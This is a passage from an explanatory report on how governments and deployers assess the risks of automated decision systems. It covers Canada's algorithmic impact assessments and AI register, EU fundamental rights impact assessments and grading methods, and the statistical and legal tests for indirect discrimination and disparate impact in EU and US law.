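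On an older version of the questionnaire, the system scored 30 raw points and was rated Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data, including four for connecting to other IT systems. Its expected effects on rights, on dignity and privacy, on health, on economic interests and on the environment added one point each, the score for "little to no impact".

The department gave thin reasons for those answers. It used the same two sentences about reducing the backlog to explain why the effects would be brief and reversible, why they would barely touch people's rights, and why they would barely touch equality and dignity. Neither sentence addresses any of these points. The department also answered that its clients were not "particularly vulnerable". Many of the claimants may have been back at work, since the model concentrates on terminated or dormant claims, but the department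 did not make that argument.

It did identify the worst outcome, in which the model puts someone owed a higher benefit in the "no change" group. It put the model's accuracy in identifying unchanged claims at 90%, which could mean either that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims or that 90% of the claims it would close are really unchanged. On the second reading, one in ten closed claims would have changed. Officers make random checks and will recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, but Level I required no notice, so a client might have no reason to ask.

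### The AI register

Departments must publish their final results on the government's Open Government Portal. One of the more recent entries, from August 2025, covers facial recognition in the passport programme. In November 2025 the government also published a register of its AI systems. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* calls the register a "minimum viable product" assembled from existing sources, including AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions.

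*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. The team counted the entries by user, developer, status and data source, then coded what the descriptions disclosed about the technology, the organisation around it and the discretion left to staff. The coding depends on the team's interpretation, and the team did not calculate how closely its members agreed. The study examines how departments describe their systems, not how well the systems work.

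Government employees were the intended users of 86% of the systems, but these systems can still harm the public. For example, a border agency tool called Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers and goods as high-risk, and travellers bear the consequences of a false match. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the tool's register entry about how officers review the flags. Across the register, departments rarely described the training that staff receive, and nearly a quarter of entries did not specify the data used.

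They also found few completed AIAs among the registered systems, and cite an earlier study that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. These figures suggest a gap between the rule and practice, but they aren't rates of non-compliance. The register includes systems that the directive doesn't cover, such as tools for translating documents, and 44% of its entries were still in development, when no final assessment is due. To calculate a compliance rate, someone would first have to work out which systems make or support administrative decisions, which isn't easy to do from the register.

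The register may also be incomplete. The immigration department accounted for nearly half of published AIAs when the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* examined them in 2024. Yet Das and colleagues could not find in the register, under the name Chinook, the department's widely criticised tool for processing visa and permit applications.

### Criticisms and revisions

The earliest complaint was that AIAs were published late or not at all. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one had been published, by the Treasury Board itself. The Treasury Board replied that each institution was responsible for publishing its own and that more would follow. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* later listed the timing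 of release as one of the problems. Since the amendments of April 2023, departments have had to publish the AIA and the findings of any peer review before launch. They now complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built.

Self-reporting is harder to fix. The main safeguard is peer review. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers should first check the AIA's answers against the available information and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new AIA, they should not continue until the department has dealt with them. This check is useful, but it starts only at Level II, so a team that understates its risks enough to reach Level I avoids review by the experts who might have noticed. At the higher levels, the department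 chooses the reviewers and may pay them, which the guide treats as a possible conflict of interest that they must disclose. Reviewers do not have to reproduce the system's outputs.

Teams also have discretion over their answers, such as whether an effect on a person's income is moderate or high. The online form for an older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* kept all answers on the user's computer and allowed any number of attempts. Repeating the assessment is sensible while a design is changing, but it also lets a team find out which answers would lower the level. Officials told the World Privacy Forum that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that assessments improve when lawyers and subject experts take part. The Treasury Board now recommends a multidisciplinary team. Its 2025 revision added more detailed questions and more room to explain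 the answers, and the newer form lists the responsible assistant deputy minister and the teams consulted.

Enforcement remains within government. The Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that federal financial administration law allows, but the directive itself provides no compensation for people whom a system wrongly refuses. To strengthen monitoring, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The proposal made no exception for Level I, so it would cover the systems that peer review does not, but the Secretariat would still rely on the department's own account.

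## Can the severity of harm to a right be graded?

Canada's questionnaire combines answers about rights, software and data into a single score, so the result doesn't show which right is most at risk. Methods from human rights practice instead grade the harm to each right separately, usually in words such as "low" or "high".

### Scale, scope and irremediability

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The principles are not binding, but they expect companies to practise human rights due diligence. This is a continuing process in which a company looks for harm connected with its business, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. A company that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harms. Severity has three parts:

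- **Scale:** how grave the harm is.
- **Scope:** how many people it affects.
- **Irremediability:** how hard it is to return those people to the position they were in before.

The relevant risk is to people, not to the company. If the Swedish benefits agency wrongly stopped a parent's allowance, the scale of the harm would depend on how much the family relied on the money, and the scope on how many other parents lost payments in the same way. The agency could pay the arrears later, but that would not undo an eviction in the meantime. A harm can also be severe in one respect and minor in another. A leak of a million email addresses has a wide scope but usually a small scale, while the wrongful arrest of one person has a large scale but a narrow scope.

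The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has adapted these criteria to AI. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes a non-binding method that companies and public bodies can use to assess how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

A HUDERIA assessment has four elements. The first is a context-based risk analysis, in which a team describes the system and the people it may affect, looks for risk factors and lists the rights at stake. A risk factor is a condition correlated with a greater chance of harm, such as a history of discrimination in the sector, and it need not be the cause. The analysis ends with triage, which keeps the process from becoming too burdensome for low-risk systems, according to the overview in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*. The other three elements are consulting the people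 affected, assessing the risks in more detail, and planning how to reduce them and provide remedies.

For each possible harm, the team can grade its probability and the three components of its severity (scale, scope and reversibility). In HUDERIA, scope covers how many people are affected, how long the effects last, and whether those people are vulnerable or have protected characteristics. This makes it harder to overlook a small minority in a large population, but it also combines different factors in one grade. Two assessors could both rate the scope as high, one because the system affects a million people and the other because it affects children.

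Test results can inform these grades but can't settle them. During the initial analysis, the team notes any bias checks already done on the data or the model. Lighthouse's figures on the Swedish model would be good evidence of how likely the model was to wrongly flag someone with a foreign background, but they would not show how badly an investigation affects that person.

### What a data protection assessment leaves out

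The GDPR already requires a related assessment, the DPIA. Under Article 35, an organisation must complete one before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The DPIA must contain at least:

- a description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
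- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures that the organisation plans to take against those risks.

If a high risk remains despite the measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

"Rights and freedoms" is not limited to data protection, so a DPIA for a credit-scoring model should also deal with discrimination, though in practice it may not. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, found that DPIAs give little attention to rights other than data protection. In later remarks quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero explains that assessors justify their final decision in the categories of data protection law, which obscures any reasoning they did about other rights.

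The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form that combines the two assessments, illustrates how this could happen. Its data protection part has separate sections for the legal basis, data minimisation, storage limits, accuracy and each of people's rights over their data. The section headed "Risks to people" takes up about two pages. A team could complete the other sections very carefully while giving hardly any thought to whether a model treats disabled applicants fairly.

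### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act requires some deployers to complete a separate fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, except when the system is for critical infrastructure. It also applies to deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Most private employers are therefore exempt, even if they use a high-risk system to screen job applicants.

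The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU's institutions and member states, sets out the required contents. According to FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the deployer must cover six elements:

- the processes in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect;
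- the specific risks of harm;
- how it will put human oversight into practice;
- what it will do if the risks materialise.

None of these elements is a test result. A deployer could describe a risk of discrimination without measuring the selection rate for any group. It can find some measurements in the information the provider must supply under Article 13, which covers the system's accuracy and its performance for specific groups. But those figures describe the people in the provider's data, and a lender in one country may have very different applicants.

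Deployers can also reuse existing work. The Act originally provided that a FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA where the DPIA already met some of the same obligations. The newer wording in *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems* lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This avoids duplication, and the description of the system should be the same in both documents. Copying the section on risks is less sensible because, if Mantelero is right about DPIAs, that section will often cover little about the rights that the FRIA is supposed to add.

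On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* states that the AI Office developed the questionnaire with input from FRA, and that its questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). An explanatory notice explains who must complete a FRIA, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The consultation is open until 15 January 2027.

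The Commission plans to turn the template into an online tool once it is final. Deployers will have to report the results to their market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the information when circumstances change. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The public will see at most a summary of the findings, which FRA says must go into the EU's public database of high-risk systems, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

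### Grading each right separately

Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks of harm but provides no scale for grading them. Mantelero has proposed one, and *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) presents a version for researchers applying for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The Commission's research department issued the note with a warning that it is not official EU guidance. It could still have some influence because, according to Rijo, ethics reviewers who follow its checklist will request an assessment when a proposal lacks one.

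The method has four levels: low, medium, high and very high. For each right, the assessor grades four things:

- **Probability:** how likely the harm is.
- **Exposure:** how many people it could reach.
- **Gravity:** how bad it would be.
- **Effort:** how hard it would be to put right.

Probability and exposure determine the likelihood of harm, and gravity and effort determine its severity. The assessor looks up each combination in a table, then combines likelihood and severity into a level of risk for that right.

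These properties are close to the UN criteria, but Mantelero's method counts the number of people affected towards likelihood instead of severity. A harm that reaches many people could therefore have a higher severity grade under HUDERIA, even if the assessors agree on every fact. Comparing the two methods' results requires looking at the underlying grades.

For example, a lender might want to use a model to decide on loan applications. In a trial on past customers, the model would have refused many people with a foreign background who repaid their loans. A refusal can keep a family from buying a home for years. The lender also stores some bank details that it doesn't need. A leak would cause moderate harm, but the details would be easy to change. The information the lender gives customers is clear. In this simplified example, the lender's tables always give the higher grade when two grades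 differ.

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium | High | High | High | High | **High** |
| Data protection | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | **Medium** |
| Consumer protection | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | **Low** |

The lender now knows to deal with discrimination first. After changing the model, it would grade the risk to that right again to see whether that risk had fallen.

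Mantelero objects to averaging the three results. Each right has its own legal protection, so a low risk to one doesn't compensate for a high risk to another. Suppose the lender counted low as 1, medium as 2, high as 3 and very high as 4. Its average would be (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2, or medium, which would hide the high risk of discrimination. If it then cut the data protection risk to low by deleting the unnecessary bank details, the average would fall to 1.67, but the applicants whom the model wrongly refuses would be no better off.

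A deployer could also lower its average by listing more rights, so a more thorough assessment could make the same system look safer. If the lender added five rights that the model barely affects, each scored 1, the average would be (3 + 2 + 1 + 5)/8, or about 1.4, which rounds to low.

Assigning numbers to the four levels is also a problem, because the levels have an order but nobody has established that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high. Suppose one system poses one high and one low risk, and another poses two medium risks. If the levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, both systems average 2. If they count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, the first system is worse, at 2.5 against 2. If they count as 1, 3, 4 and 5, the second is worse, at 3 against 2.5. All three scales keep the levels in order, so the ranking of the two systems depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

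Grading in words instead of numbers avoids false precision but doesn't remove all of these choices. The method still combines four grades within each right, and the tables determine how much each one counts. If the lender's tables gave the lower of two grades instead of the higher, its risk of discrimination would drop from high to medium and its risk to data protection from medium to low, with no change in the evidence. An organisation should therefore fix and publish its tables before it grades anything. Some critics object more fundamentally that nobody can calculate a risk to a right at all.

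With separate grades, the lender also still has to decide whether to use a model that has one high, one medium and one low risk. That is probably right, because a court that weighs one right against another, or against a public aim, has to give reasons for the particular interference. Averaging the grades would only hide that those reasons were missing.

Deployers who want to take a similar approach can now use free software from APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reported in October that the tool runs on Windows, macOS and Linux and rates four risk indicators for each right a system affects. A common tool should make the format of assessments easier to compare, but their quality will still depend on whether the person entering the grades has evidence for them.

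### What providers and deployers know

All these methods assume that the assessor can recognise which rights are at stake. FRA investigated this through 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered systems used in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, in five areas: asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public, individually or in focus groups.

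None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most concentrated on data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks, which is consistent with Mantelero's finding on DPIAs. Some also looked at bias, and awareness of discrimination had grown since a similar FRA study in 2020. But providers and deployers often overlooked the rights most closely connected with their own field. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in employment the right to engage in work, and nobody in law enforcement the presumption of innocence.

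Interviewees may have considered rights they didn't mention. The sample is also small, and the duty to complete a FRIA did not yet apply. But an assessor who has to list the affected rights without help, as the interviewees did, could easily leave out the most important one, and no grading scale can correct for that omission. FRA wants the official guidance to give practical examples for each high-risk area.

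Some organisations relied on assumptions where they could have looked for evidence. A deployer of a system that finds information on asylum seekers' countries of origin called it an "unspoken premise" that the system didn't compromise the right to asylum or a fair trial. One employer had measured bias by gender and age, but told FRA that the results had led to no new processes or policies. A provider said that too few customers had asked about fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines.

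The measures people described for reducing risk were just as uneven. They ranged from bias tests to external audits and relied heavily on human oversight, but FRA found few examples and little evidence of what works. This matters for grading because a deployer usually lowers its risk level because of these measures. If a lender reduces a risk from high to medium because staff review every refusal, the new grade is only as reliable as the evidence that reviewers notice and correct mistakes.

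FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise. Under Article 77 of the Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation on a high-risk system. In some situations they can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing, which would let them compare a deployer's grades with measurements of the system.

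### Whether assessors agree

A grading method is an executable evaluation only if assessors agree, and the FRA interviews give some reason to doubt that they will. The Act has an exemption, often called the filter, for systems that fall within Annex III but don't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they perform only a preparatory task. In some cases, people FRA interviewed about the same system disagreed on whether it was high-risk. FRA suggests this may be because they knew different amounts about the system and the Act.

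FRA also cites a 2023 review of more than 100 business AI systems, in which the German organisation appliedAI found it unclear whether 40% were high-risk. The review predates the final text of the Act, and the filter added later may have made classification even harder.

These findings are only indirect evidence because they concern classifying systems, not grading harms. Grading is likely to be harder. Classification is a choice between two categories, while Mantelero's method requires four grades for each right, each on a four-level scale, which allows 256 combinations per right. Assessors can also disagree about which rights to include.

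Mantelero advises assessors to report how far the experts involved agreed with each other. The simplest figure is the percentage of grades on which they match, but chance alone can make it high. Suppose two assessors use only two grades, and each rates 80% of the risks as low and 20% as high. They would match 68% of the time even if they assigned those grades at random, because (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68. If they actually matched on 70%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, which is barely better than chance. With four levels, the calculation should also treat a disagreement between low and very high as worse than one between high and very high, as weighted kappa does.

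Alongside the consultation, the European Commission invited deployers to test the draft FRIA template and gave them until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. Each participant will apply the template to one of their own systems, which should reveal questions that they find unclear or can't answer. The test could also show whether the answers are reproducible, but the AI Office would need to have at least two teams assess the same system independently.

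## Which statistics show unlawful discrimination?

A deployer that grades its risk of discrimination as high still doesn't know whether its system breaks the law. Statistics can show that a system refuses women more often than men, how large the gap is and whether chance could explain it. But whether the gap is unlawful also depends on which people the law compares and whether the duty-holder has a good enough reason for the difference.

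### Indirect discrimination in EU law

In EU law, a claim that a neutral rule indirectly discriminates has four steps. First, the claimant identifies an affected group with a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Second, the claimant identifies a comparator, usually people in a similar situation whom the rule treats better. Third, the claimant shows that the rule puts the protected group at a "particular disadvantage". This establishes a *prima facie* case, so the court will find discrimination unless the duty-holder rebuts it. Fourth, the duty-holder can try to justify the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

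The contested rule determines who belongs in the comparison. The EU's Court of Justice once rejected figures showing that women did most of the part-time work in Berlin, because the rule applied throughout Germany. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) point out in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that the choice is harder for online systems. If an algorithm filters candidates for a job advertised worldwide, the comparison could include everyone who might have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants. Each choice could produce a different gap between groups for the same algorithm.

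The Court has no general threshold for a particular disadvantage. It usually relies on phrases such as "considerably more" women than men. In the few cases with figures, it found a *prima facie* case when women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the affected group. One of its advocates general, who advise the judges, thought 60% would probably be too low. The Court can accept a smaller disparity if it has persisted for a long time.

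Claimants don't always need statistics. When a German state gave preference to job applicants who had done military service, the Court could see that this disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve. A machine learning model's effect is rarely this obvious, so statistics are likely to matter more in AI cases.

### Disparate impact in US law

The US doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act even if the company had not intended to discriminate. Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991.

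The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law, sets out three steps for a case that reaches trial:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
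3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step requires more than figures for the whole workforce. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery staff were non-white and most staff in other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that they also had to identify the specific practice that caused the difference. Someone testing a model that screens CVs would therefore need the selection rates at that stage of hiring, as well as the final list of people hired.

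### US federal rules at the end of 2026

Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, but federal agencies have dropped most of their rules on it since the president's order of April 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department rescinded part of its civil rights regulations in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported. These changes leave a large gap in Title VI enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private claimants can't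 enforce disparate-impact regulations.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It took effect on 21 July 2026. By then the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the statute. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act,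 under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015.

The Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. In its view, a disparity should lead to liability only when it strongly suggests intentional discrimination. It wants courts to presume that requirements such as aptitude tests are job-related, and to accept any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose. Claimants would need specific evidence of an equally effective alternative.

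This would make a statistical case much harder to win, but a presumption in the employer's favour is difficult to reconcile with the 1991 amendment, which requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related. Congress adopted that wording to reverse part of *Wards Cove*. The opinion, which is not a court ruling, binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) confirms that private and state-law claims can continue. An employer that stops testing its hiring model because the EEOC has lost interest could still lose a private lawsuit. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

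### Four-fifths and significance

The best-known threshold in this area comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It uses a ratio of selection rates, which New York City's hiring audits also report:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allow a smaller gap to count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap to be discounted if it rests on small numbers. They were still in force in June 2026, but the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind "decades-old guidelines" on hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description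 fits the Uniform Guidelines. Rescinding them would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's regulations but would not change the statute.

The result can depend on whether the tester counts successes or failures. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified, and the Court did not consider the difference large enough to indicate discrimination. The ratio of the qualifying rates is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women did not qualify, and the ratio of those rates is 0.73, which would fail. The problem is worse when the harmful outcome is rare. The Swedish benefits model selected women for investigation at more than 1.5 times the rate of men, but it selected less than 1% of either sex, so the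 ratio of the proportions not selected is almost exactly 1.

A significance test measures how surprising a gap would be if the system treated both groups alike. For two large groups with selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the usual statistic is:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. US courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. This test is better than a fixed ratio for ruling out chance, but it doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to matter. If a platform accepts 28.0% of a million women and 28.2% of a million men, *z* is about 3.1, although the impact ratio is 0.99. With small groups, even a large gap may not be statistically significant.

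### Demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues identify two tests in the case law of the Court of Justice. Both use the make-up of the groups that do well and badly under a rule:

A = protected people in the advantaged group / everyone in the advantaged group

D = protected people in the disadvantaged group / everyone in the disadvantaged group

Demographic disparity exists if D is greater than A, and its size is D − A. The stricter test, which the paper calls negative dominance, requires D to be above 50% and A below 50%. Judges developed this test in early sex discrimination cases, where the protected group was about half the population and the two tests gave similar results.

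Negative dominance works badly for minorities. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees makes a decision that harms all 10 Black employees. If it also harms 10 white employees, Black employees are no longer a majority of those harmed, so the company passes even though it has harmed 100% of its Black employees and 10% of its white employees. Wachter and colleagues want courts to use demographic disparity instead. Under that measure, the disparity would disappear only if the company harmed all the white employees too.

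They also argue that demographic disparity fits the approach the Court called "best" in *Seymour-Smith*, which is to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot satisfy a rule with the proportions for women. The Court hasn't applied this approach consistently. In *Bilka*, a case about part-time workers excluded from a company pension, it considered only the disadvantaged group, although the company had figures showing that women made up 72% of its workforce and received 81.3% of its pensions.

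### When a disparity disappears

Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) measures the gap again after dividing people into groups that share some other attribute, such as the job they applied for. If group *r* contains *n*ᵣ of the *n* people affected, the average is:

CDD = (1/*n*) × Σ *n*ᵣ(Dᵣ − Aᵣ)

The following example involves an employer that uses a model to select candidates for two jobs.

| | Women who applied | Women accepted | Men who applied | Men accepted |
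|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Job B | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **280 (28%)** | **1,000** | **520 (52%)** |

Overall, 28% of women and 52% of men are accepted, an impact ratio of 0.54, far below the four-fifths threshold. The gap is about 11 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Women make up 35% of those accepted (280 of 800) and 60% of those rejected (720 of 1,200). These shares give a demographic disparity of 25 percentage points and also meet the test for negative dominance.

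In job A, women are 80% of those accepted and 80% of those rejected. In job B, they are 20% of both groups. The disparity is zero in each job, so conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is zero. Women do worse overall because most of them applied for the job that is harder to get.

A well-known 1970s study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, found a similar pattern. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Wachter and colleagues use figures for six departments, in which women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. After they conditioned on department, the shares were 42% and 40%, a small difference in women's favour.

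Whether the employer may condition on job type is a legal question that cannot be answered from the statistics alone. If candidates chose freely between the jobs and the claimant is challenging how the model ranks them, comparing candidates within each job seems right. If the employer's advertising system showed job B mainly to men, the unequal applications are part of the complaint, and conditioning on job type would hide the practice that caused them.

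Courts have differed on whether comparisons across jobs can support an inference of discrimination. In *Wards Cove*, the US Supreme Court would not infer discrimination from a difference in racial makeup between two kinds of work. In *Enderby* (1993), the Court of Justice compared the pay of speech therapists, who were mostly women, with that of pharmacists, who were more often men. It held that a marked difference in pay between two jobs of equal value could require the employer to justify the difference. Conditioning on job type in *Enderby* would have removed the disparity the claimant complained about.

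### Can fairness be automated?

Wachter and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate fairness while fully respecting EU law. They call the law's approach "contextual equality", meaning that judges decide from the facts of each case which groups to compare, how much disparity is too much and what evidence to accept. Developers who coded one answer into their systems would be making decisions that belong to courts, and they could pick whichever metric made their product look best.

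In *Maniero*, a German foundation offered scholarships only to people who had passed the first state law examination in Germany. A man with a law degree from another country claimed that this was indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin. The Court of Justice disagreed because nothing showed that the requirement affected one ethnic group more than others. It required a "specific concrete comparison" instead of a general one.

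In *Jyske Finans*, a Danish lender asked a car loan applicant born outside the EU for extra identification. The Court held that country of birth was not enough to presume that someone belonged to a particular ethnic group, and that a country can't be assumed to have only one ethnic origin. But a Swedish labour court accepted, without comparing specific ethnic groups, that a language requirement could disadvantage anyone who wasn't Swedish. It then ruled that the requirement was justified.

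The figures on the Swedish benefits model show a large disparity for people with a foreign background, a category based on where they and their parents were born. After *Jyske Finans*, a court might decide that this disparity doesn't establish ethnic discrimination. A claimant would probably need figures for particular ethnic groups, or evidence that birthplace was a reliable proxy for ethnicity.

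A statistical disparity can also be legally irrelevant if it appears only when characteristics are combined. In *Parris*, the Court held that a pension rule could not discriminate through the combined effect of age and sexual orientation if it did not discriminate on either ground alone. On this reading, engineers who test for bias against older gay men could find a serious disparity that EU discrimination law does not cover.

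Wachter and colleagues propose automating part of the work by having every system produce conditional demographic disparity (CDD) figures as standard evidence, so that claimants and companies could argue from the same numbers. The figures would show the size of the gap, but judges would still choose the conditioning attributes and decide how much disparity is acceptable. They recommend CDD over a significance test partly because it is easier for judges to understand.

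A common measure would be useful, especially for people who can't afford their own statistician, but CDD has some limitations as a summary:

- **Gaps can cancel out.** If women have a disparity of ten points in one department and men have the same disparity in another of equal size, CDD is zero. A report should therefore include the figures for each group.
- **The size depends on the population.** Suppose a system accepts 50% of the majority and 25% of a minority. If the two groups are the same size, the disparity is about 27 percentage points. If the minority is 1% of applicants, it is about one point, although each member still has half the chance of success. The disparity doesn't vanish, as it does under negative dominance, but a judge could easily dismiss it as trivial. Reporting selection rates as well would prevent this.
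- **Conditioning can hide discrimination.** A company could condition on ratings from biased managers and report no disparity among people with equal ratings.

In the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) takes a more favourable view of formal tests. Ferrara argues that comparing one number with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a method that adapts to the size of the group and calculates the smallest disparity that the data could reveal. A second method, for rankings from a closed system, removes the influence of relevant features, such as education, and tests whether the ranking is still associated with a protected characteristic.

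These methods would catch errors that a simple average misses, but they don't answer the main objection, because someone still has to decide whether education is a legitimate reason for ranking people differently. That is the same kind of decision as whether to condition on job type. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that legislators instead write more specific rules for each sector. A rule for credit scoring could specify the comparison and the acceptable reasons in advance. That would make testing much easier, although it would give up some of the flexibility that Wachter and colleagues value.

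### Metrics that preserve existing bias

Many fairness metrics compare a model's errors instead of its selection rates. Equalised odds, for example, requires the same true positive and false positive rates for each group. These metrics depend on the data that the tester treats as correct.

Suppose a company's managers promoted 40% of men and 20% of women with similar records, and the company trained a model on those decisions. A model that copied the decisions perfectly would make no errors when measured against them, so it would satisfy equalised odds while promoting men at twice the rate of women. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call metrics of this kind "bias preserving". "Bias transforming" metrics, such as demographic parity, don't treat the managers' decisions as the standard, so the model would fail.

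They argue that EU equality law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. An organisation that uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions about individuals may therefore create a *prima facie* case against itself and have to justify the result. They recommend bias-transforming metrics instead. The argument is persuasive when the training data record human judgements, like the managers' promotions, but weaker when they record something closer to a fact, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. A lender would have a stronger justification for using repayment records, because ignoring them could lead to loans that people can't afford.

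In the United States, correcting for past inequality carries its own legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. But the Court accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Under *Ricci*, an employer is therefore much safer testing and adjusting a model before anyone has applied than throwing out results afterwards.

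### Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

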